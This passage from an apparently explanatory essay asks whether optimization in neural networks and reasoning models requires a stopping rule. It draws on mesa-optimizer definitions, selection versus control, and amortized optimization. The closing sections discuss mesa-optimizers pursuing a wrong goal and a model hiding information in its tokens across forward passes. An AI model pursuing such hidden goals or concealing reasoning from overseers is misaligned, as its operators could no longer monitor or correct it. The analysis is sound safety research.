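*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication, found that models could solve river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs, so the number of moves alone doesn't determine when they fail. It also reports that models use far fewer tokens on tasks they perceive as beyond their abilities. Such a model would be giving up, which could be sensible, but its decision would depend on how likely success seemed rather than on a check against the objective. The drop in tokens could also come from a simpler learned association, such as responding to unfamiliar prompts with short reasoning, rather than from an estimate of difficulty.

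Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) argue in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* that reasoning models wander through possible solutions instead of covering them systematically. They report invalid steps, repeated exploration of the same options and conclusions that don't follow from the reasoning. An unsystematic search can still run until a candidate passes. But without a record of which candidates have failed, a wandering model can't reliably distinguish a problem with no solution from one it hasn't yet solved.

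### A test of the objective or a learned habit?

The evidence suggests that models decide when to stop by a learned habit that responds to the transcript, rather than by reliably testing whether they have met the objective. They continue after finding correct answers and stop on answers that the stated rules would reject. On the hardest puzzles, they reduce their effort instead of using up their budget. The probes and the shorter successful transcripts suggest that the habit is still sensitive to progress. On some problems, the model may also write out a test and act on its result, as in the example with squares. The experiments are evidence that models don't generally do this, but they can't rule it out in individual cases.

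Some recent work on early stopping measures whether an answer has settled, which is easier to establish than whether it is right. *ESTAR* (2026) calls a stopping point safe if the model, forced to answer there, would give the same answer as after its full reasoning. Stopping early with a wrong answer therefore counts as safe if the full reasoning leads to the same wrong answer. Like the rule that ends a loop near a fixed point, this criterion tests only whether more computation would change the result.

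A model's confidence isn't a dependable substitute. *When Is Thinking Enough?* cites a 2025 finding that even leading reasoning models are overconfident, especially when they are wrong, and become more overconfident the longer they reason. A probe can still be well calibrated, because researchers fit it to labelled answers, whereas the model's token probabilities have no such correction.

To show that a model stops because of a test, researchers would have to alter its internal signal of correctness without changing the text, then see whether the probability of the closing marker changes. *Prune to Probe* (2026) comes closest. It temporarily disturbs selected parts of a model's internal state during reasoning and compares the effect on stopping with that of matched random disturbances. The effect was specific enough to help decide when to stop, although this reduced reasoning tokens by only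 about 1.1%. According to the paper, the effect reflects how stable the model's decision is, not whether it is correct.

The main experiments on probes, forced continuation and puzzles all used models from 2024 and 2025. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), a follow-up on the Tower of Hanoi, again used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models. No one appears to have published a repeat of these experiments on models released in 2026. The puzzle sizes at which the older models failed are probably a poor guide to where current models fail, and newer training methods may also have changed how models stop.

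## Does optimization require a stopping rule?

The main definitions of optimization don't specify how it ends. They differ on other points, such as whether a system has to compare candidates or recover from disturbances. If optimization required a reliable test of success, most of the systems described so far would not qualify. The networks that take one gradient step per layer have no such test, fixed-point loops stop when their state settles, and reasoning models seem to stop largely according to patterns learned in training.

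### What the 2019 definition leaves open

To count a system as an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues require an internal search and an explicit objective, but they set no condition on when the search ends. They also seem to include searches with a limit. One of their examples of a neural network that optimizes is TreeQN, which estimates the value of a move by searching a tree of predicted future states. Its designers fixed the depth of that tree in advance.

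"Risks from Learned Optimization" measures optimization power by how many times a system can halve the set of possibilities it is choosing from, so picking one plan out of 1,024 takes ten halvings. It notes that a trained model can make only a limited number of halvings because its computing power is limited. On this measure, a search that is cut short is weaker but still counts as a search.

The requirement of an explicit objective is harder to meet. A network that takes one gradient step per layer computes its error on each example but never combines the errors into a loss. If the loss has to appear as a number inside the system, the network isn't an optimizer. That reading would also exclude a program that runs gradient descent from a formula for the gradient, because a gradient update doesn't use the value of the loss. This would be odd, since Hubinger and colleagues count the learning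 algorithms of machine learning as optimizers. The definition's wording also allows a looser reading, in which the errors are enough because they determine both the loss and the direction that reduces it.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained why the definition concerns a system's internal workings. Two models can behave identically in training when one optimizes for an internal objective and the other follows rules of thumb, but they may then behave very differently in new situations. Researchers need to know what an optimizer looks like inside to estimate which kind of model training is likely to produce.

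He also argued that if a model searches a large space and selects its output by some criterion, that criterion becomes an objective of sorts, because so much selection has gone into the output. This argument depends on the amount of selection, so it applies equally to a search that ends after a preset number of candidates.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski wrote the essay *Selection vs Control* in response to the 2019 definition. He argues that people use "optimization" for two different kinds of process. In selection, a system tries out candidates, gets feedback on each and outputs one of them. In control, it has only one attempt and has to steer as it goes, like a heat-seeking missile, which can't fly several routes and keep the best one. Demski points out that the 2019 definition covers only selection, and he doesn't want to restrict the word to either kind.

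Neither selection nor control needs a stopping rule. The most basic form of selection is a filter, which accepts some candidates and rejects others in a single pass. Demski considers it a limited optimizer because it has only one iteration. A thermostat, which is a controller, keeps responding to the temperature for as long as it has power, and it would be useless if it shut down permanently the first time the room was warm enough.

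The five-layer regression network has features of both selection and control. As in selection, only its final prediction matters, so training can produce step sizes that make the intermediate results worse. But the network follows a single path through the possible weights and can't return to earlier ones, which is more like control.

Gradient descent is a local search, meaning that it only makes small changes to its current candidate. Demski treats local search as selection with a controller inside it. The controller selects what to try next, and its selections have to be good because every evaluation takes computation. The five-layer network has this controller, but it doesn't score the candidates that the controller produces. Demski also describes an extreme case, which he classes as pure control, where evaluation takes so much computation that a search has to output one candidate without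 checking it. The five-layer network comes close to this case because it uses the slope of the loss to choose its next weight and never evaluates the loss itself.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge draws a different distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimizer works out an answer to the specific problem it is given, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves. An amortized optimizer applies a learned mapping from problems to answers to new problems. Learning the mapping takes a lot of computation, but the mapping can then be used many times. *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization* describes such methods as a way to solve similar problems repeatedly, sometimes many orders of magnitude faster than without amortization.

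According to Millidge, a direct optimizer with unlimited computation would find the best solution to the problem, while an amortized one would give the best guess that its training data support. A network of fixed depth can't use extra computation, so this difference can be tested only on a looped version. When von Oswald and colleagues applied their trained layer repeatedly, the loss diverged, but with damping it kept falling for 50 steps. The layer had therefore learned a direct method whose step size suited only a single use.

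Amortization can also be partial. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2025) sorts methods by what they learn in advance, which can be a starting point, an update rule or the whole mapping from data to prediction. The regression network learned its update rule in training, but it still has to compute the right weight from each prompt. Millidge describes similar mixtures in game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, where a learned network guides a tree search.

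Millidge thinks a fixed-length forward pass, with no recurrence and no support for branching, makes it quite hard for a network to contain a *powerful* mesa-optimizer. But he lists in-context linear regression as a possible early example of a mesa-optimizer within one forward pass, so he treats the fixed length as a limit on how powerful a mesa-optimizer can be. He says he is fairly uncertain about the whole subject.

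### Can the network switch to another objective?

Some critics of the claim that these regression networks are mesa-optimizers argue that a real optimizer must also be retargetable, meaning that it could apply the same procedure to a different objective. The regression networks can't do this because their weights compute the gradient of one particular loss and contain no general method for finding gradients.

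Suppose a prompt has three examples, all with input 1, and labels 2, 2 and 8. The weight that minimizes squared error is 4, the average of the labels. The weight that minimizes absolute error is 2, the middle label. To minimize absolute error, each example's contribution to the weight update would have to be the same size, however large its error. In a linear attention layer, the contribution grows with the error. No choice of the layer's own weights would change this, because the layer only adds and multiplies.

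The network can still move towards any weight that fits the examples. If the inputs 1 and 2 have the labels 6 and 12 instead of 2 and 4, it moves towards a weight of 6 instead of 2. But it can't change how it measures a bad fit.

Critics want this property because without it the word "optimizer" might apply to everything. Any program maximizes a function defined to be highest when the program does exactly what it does. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about bottle caps, which perfectly satisfy the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. That objective is empty because it predicts nothing we didn't already know, but squared error predicts the small networks' outputs on prompts they weren't trained on.

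Requiring retargetability also excludes a lot of ordinary optimization software. The solver in MesaNet handles only one type of equation, but most people would still call it an optimizer. It is also unclear how much editing the test should allow. A network might switch between three losses depending on the prompt, or an engineer might be able to switch its loss by changing one number in its weights. If the engineer has to replace half the layers, the result is arguably a new network.

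Retargetability doesn't depend on how a computation ends. A program that takes five gradient steps on whatever loss it receives is retargetable, even though it never checks whether it has succeeded. A program that stops once the squared error is below 0.01 does make that check, but it isn't retargetable if it can only fit a line.

### Fixed budgets in ordinary optimization

The most obvious reason not to count a fixed number of steps as optimization is that nothing in the network detects failure. In the earlier example, when the inputs doubled, the five-layer network output 12 instead of 6, and no part of it responded to the error.

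Ordinary training can fail in the same way. Engineers often train a network for a preset number of updates, and they call this optimization even if the final loss is bad. They usually monitor the loss and restart a run that goes wrong, so perhaps the whole system, including the engineers, contains a test of success. But the training algorithm would make the same updates if nobody were monitoring it, so it would be strange to say that it optimizes only when somebody is.

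A fixed network also uses the same amount of computation on easy and hard problems, but so does exhaustive search, which is one of the clearest examples of search with an explicit objective. To find the best of 1,000 candidates, a program has to score all 1,000, even if the best one comes first. It stops at the end of the list, regardless of how good the best candidate is.

A program that stops at the first candidate to pass a test is doing what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, which is less demanding than optimizing. It finds an acceptable candidate but may miss a better one. A search for the best candidate doesn't use a "good enough" test, so optimization can't require one.

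A more serious objection is that exhaustive search compares candidates, while the five-layer network keeps adjusting one. The network has no record of its best weight so far, so it would output a worse one if its last step landed there. But if search requires comparing complete candidates, then plain gradient descent isn't a search even when it runs until the loss is small, because it compares each candidate's loss with a limit, not with the other candidates.

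Defenders of gradient descent can reply that the gradient itself contains a comparison. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the gradient at W = 1 is −2.5, so a slightly larger W gives a lower loss and a slightly smaller W gives a higher one. Each step moves W in the direction that lowers the loss rather than the one that raises it.

This reply is convincing for a series of steps but not for a single one. Starting from zero, one layer's entire prediction is

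(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ · x

where x is the test input. This is a weighted sum of the labels, and calling it a search explains nothing further. With several layers, each one responds to the error that the previous ones left, and the idea of a search helps to explain what the later layers do. The number of steps therefore does matter to whether "search" is a good description, even though a stopping rule doesn't.

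### Finding the minimum without testing for it

Gradient descent also stops changing the answer on its own when it reaches a minimum, because each step is proportional to the gradient, which is zero there. In the example with the inputs 1 and 2, the weight is within two millionths of the right answer after 20 steps. A stopping rule would save computation after that, but it wouldn't noticeably improve the prediction.

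A preset number of steps only works if there are enough steps and they are the right size. Otherwise, the weight may keep overshooting or the steps may run out too early, as in the earlier examples. A stopping test wouldn't fix either problem by itself, but it would keep the program from returning an unfinished answer as a finished one.

The closed formula for the best weight gives 10/5 = 2 for the same two examples, with no repetition. If "optimization" means finding the minimum, the formula does it better than any number of gradient steps, and without a test of the answer. So solving an optimization problem doesn't require a stopping rule.

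It doesn't help much in deciding what counts as a mesa-optimizer, though. The formula gives an answer without a search through alternatives, so under the 2019 definition it probably solves an optimization problem without being an optimizer. A network that implements gradient descent fits the definition better because it moves through a series of candidates.

### Does unrolling a search preserve it?

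For labels up to 200, the eleven-step network described earlier gives the same answers as the open-ended program, because it tests the loss after every step and cancels all later updates once the test succeeds. If the open-ended program is an optimizer, it seems arbitrary to say that this network is not.

One could object that equal outputs aren't enough, because the 2019 definition concerns the algorithm. A table listing the right answer for every permitted input would also match the program's outputs, but it doesn't search. On this view, unrolling preserves the program's behaviour but not its mechanism.

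That is a fair objection to the argument from equal outputs, but an unrolled network is much closer to the original program than a table is. It still goes through the same candidates in the same order and tests each one. But it no longer has a loop. Each step has its own copy of the calculation, so an engineer who wants to change the objective has to edit eleven copies instead of one. If training continues, the copies could gradually turn into eleven different operations, because nothing keeps them the same.

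The two systems also behave differently outside the permitted range. With labels of 20,000 and −20,000, the open-ended program takes 18 steps. The unrolled network has only eleven steps, so it halts with a loss of about 48 even though it has not passed its stopping test.

The argument from unrolling is even weaker for trained networks. Von Oswald and colleagues didn't build their networks by unrolling a loop, so matching outputs alone can't show that the networks contain an unrolled loop. The evidence that the smaller networks perform gradient descent comes from their weights as well as their predictions.

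### Does the computation recover from a disturbance?

Alex Flint defines optimization by how a whole system behaves over time. Flint calls something an optimizing system if it tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a small set of target states, and still does so after a disturbance. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies, but billiard balls don't, because a nudge changes where they come to rest. Flint also excludes an ordinary feed-forward network that recognizes faces.

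The definition includes no stopping rule, and the ball doesn't have one, but an optimizing system does need time to converge. In Flint's main computing example, a program finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its current estimate while it is running, the next steps move the estimate back toward the square root of two, and the program gives the same answer as before if it has enough time.

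Neither Flint nor von Oswald and colleagues apply this test to networks that take one gradient step per layer, so the results below are derived from the earlier example and are not a published finding. The examples are again (1, 2) and (2, 4), the test input is 3 and the right answer is 6. The disturbance comes after the second of the five steps.

A system that stores the weight W explicitly and rereads the original examples halves any error in W at every step. If a disturbance adds 1.0 to W, the three remaining steps reduce its effect to 0.125. The system ends with W = 2.0625 instead of 1.9375, which happens to be just as close to the right value of 2.

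In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, the updates don't depend on the running prediction, so later layers leave an error of 1.0 in that prediction unchanged. If a label slot is disturbed instead, the later layers treat the altered label as data and fit it.

| Disturbance after two steps | Prediction after three more steps | Prediction with unlimited further steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.81 | 6 |
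| Explicit weight raised by 1, examples intact | 6.19 | 6 |
| Running prediction raised by 1 | 6.81 | 7 |
| Label slot of the first example raised by 1 | 6.34 | 6.6 |

The construction fails the test for both of these single-slot disturbances, and more layers wouldn't help. But it recovers if a disturbance shifts every slot as a different weight would have. To raise the implied weight by 1, the disturbance has to lower the two label slots by 1 and 2 and raise the prediction by 3. The remaining layers then correct it as they would correct a bad starting weight. Random errors are unlikely to be coordinated like this.

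Adding a test of success wouldn't repair the construction. Suppose a designer repeats the layer until the loss in the label slots is below 0.01. If the prediction is disturbed, the label slots still shrink towards zero, so the loop passes the test and stops with an answer near 7. If a label slot is disturbed, the loop never stops, because no single weight fits the altered labels and the loss can't fall below 0.2.

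Recovery depends on where the computation stores its estimate and whether the original data survive. A stopping rule helps only when both allow recovery. Suppose a disturbance adds 10 to the explicit weight instead of 1. With three steps left, the weight ends at about 3.19 and the prediction at about 9.6. A program that continues until the loss is below 0.01 takes seven more steps and gets close to 6. So a fixed budget limits how large a disturbance the system can correct and how late it can occur.

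Flint's test helps tell these designs apart, but it is too broad to identify mesa-optimizers. A metal bar whose temperature evens out passes this test, because it moves towards a small set of states and recovers from disturbances. So does the earlier loop that halves its state at every iteration and ends at zero regardless of the question. The test can also exclude methods that find the correct answer. The closed formula finds the exact minimum when left alone, but if someone changes its sum from 10 to 11, the answer becomes 2.2 and nothing corrects it.

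### What depends on the answer for safety

The worry about mesa-optimizers is partly that a model might use far more computation in a search than it ever did in training, and find extreme actions that nobody saw when testing it. An ordinary forward pass can't do this because it has the same number of layers in use as in training, but the open-ended program can. If its labels never exceed 200 in training, it needs at most 11 steps, but it takes 18 when the labels grow to 20,000.

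Extra steps on a regression problem just improve the fit, but in a search through plans they could turn up plans unlike any the model produced in training. Millidge argues that a direct optimizer's behaviour can diverge arbitrarily from its past behaviour if it has enough computation, whereas an amortized optimizer will probably stay closer to what it did before. A stopping rule is one way to increase computation, but an operator can also do so by raising the number of iterations in a looped model or the token limit of a reasoning model, even if the model never decides when to stop.

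Hubinger's favourite example on AXRP shows where a fixed budget would help. A model learns to solve small mazes that have a green arrow at the exit, then faces larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. It may have learned to go to the exit or to the arrow, and we can't tell which from its behaviour in the small mazes. The bad case is a model that still solves mazes well but heads for the arrow.

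If the model plans its whole route in one forward pass, a large maze may require more steps than the model has, in which case it reaches neither the arrow nor the intended goal. An open-ended search could still find a route to the arrow. The fixed limit on steps protects against pursuing the wrong goal only when problems are harder than those in training. If someone moves the arrow inside a maze of the usual size, the model has enough steps to pursue the wrong goal.

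Others reply that the danger comes from the objective, not from how long the search runs. A program that minimizes (x² − 2)² to find a square root of two is harmless even if it runs forever. Hubinger and colleagues are likewise most concerned about objectives and search procedures that generalize to the real world. This is a good reason not to find the regression networks alarming, whether or not we call them optimizers. But search length still matters, because if two models have the same harmful objective, the one that can search further can usually do more damage.

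The budget may also affect whether training produces a mesa-optimizer in the first place. Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of this, in which the total optimization applied to each kind of task is

(P − f(x))/N + x

Here P is the optimization that training can supply, N is the number of different kinds of task, and x is the optimization the trained model does itself when it runs. Training uses f(x) of P to produce a model that can do this. All of these except N are measured in bits, or halvings of the search space. Suppose P is 1,000 and training uses 200 bits to produce a model that supplies 5 bits itself. With ten kinds of task, the total is 85 bits per task, compared with 100 if training supplies all the optimization. With 100 kinds of task, it is 13 bits compared with 10, so the mesa-optimizer gives more optimization per task.

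Suppose instead that the network is so shallow that its own search can supply only 1 bit, while learning that search still takes as many bits as before. The total for 100 kinds of task falls to 9 bits, and training does better without the search. The numbers are invented, and Hubinger and colleagues call their formula a toy model, but the example shows how a tight limit on steps could remove the incentive to learn a search.

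They also suggest that penalizing running time would favour ready-made rules over search. From this they speculatively conjecture that the shallowest possible circuit for a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer. A language model with layers to spare is not the shallowest circuit, so even if the conjecture is true, it wouldn't rule out a mesa-optimizer there.

A limit on each forward pass also doesn't limit everything the model does. Millidge considers mesa-optimizers that run across several passes by hiding information in the tokens written in earlier passes for use in later ones. Demski suggests that a system could powerfully pursue something as a controller, without internal search. He thinks such a system could be severely misaligned, though not through an explicitly planned betrayal. An agent that runs one forward pass before each action could work this way. The number of layers limits how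 much it can compute before each action, but it can keep correcting its course for as long as it runs.
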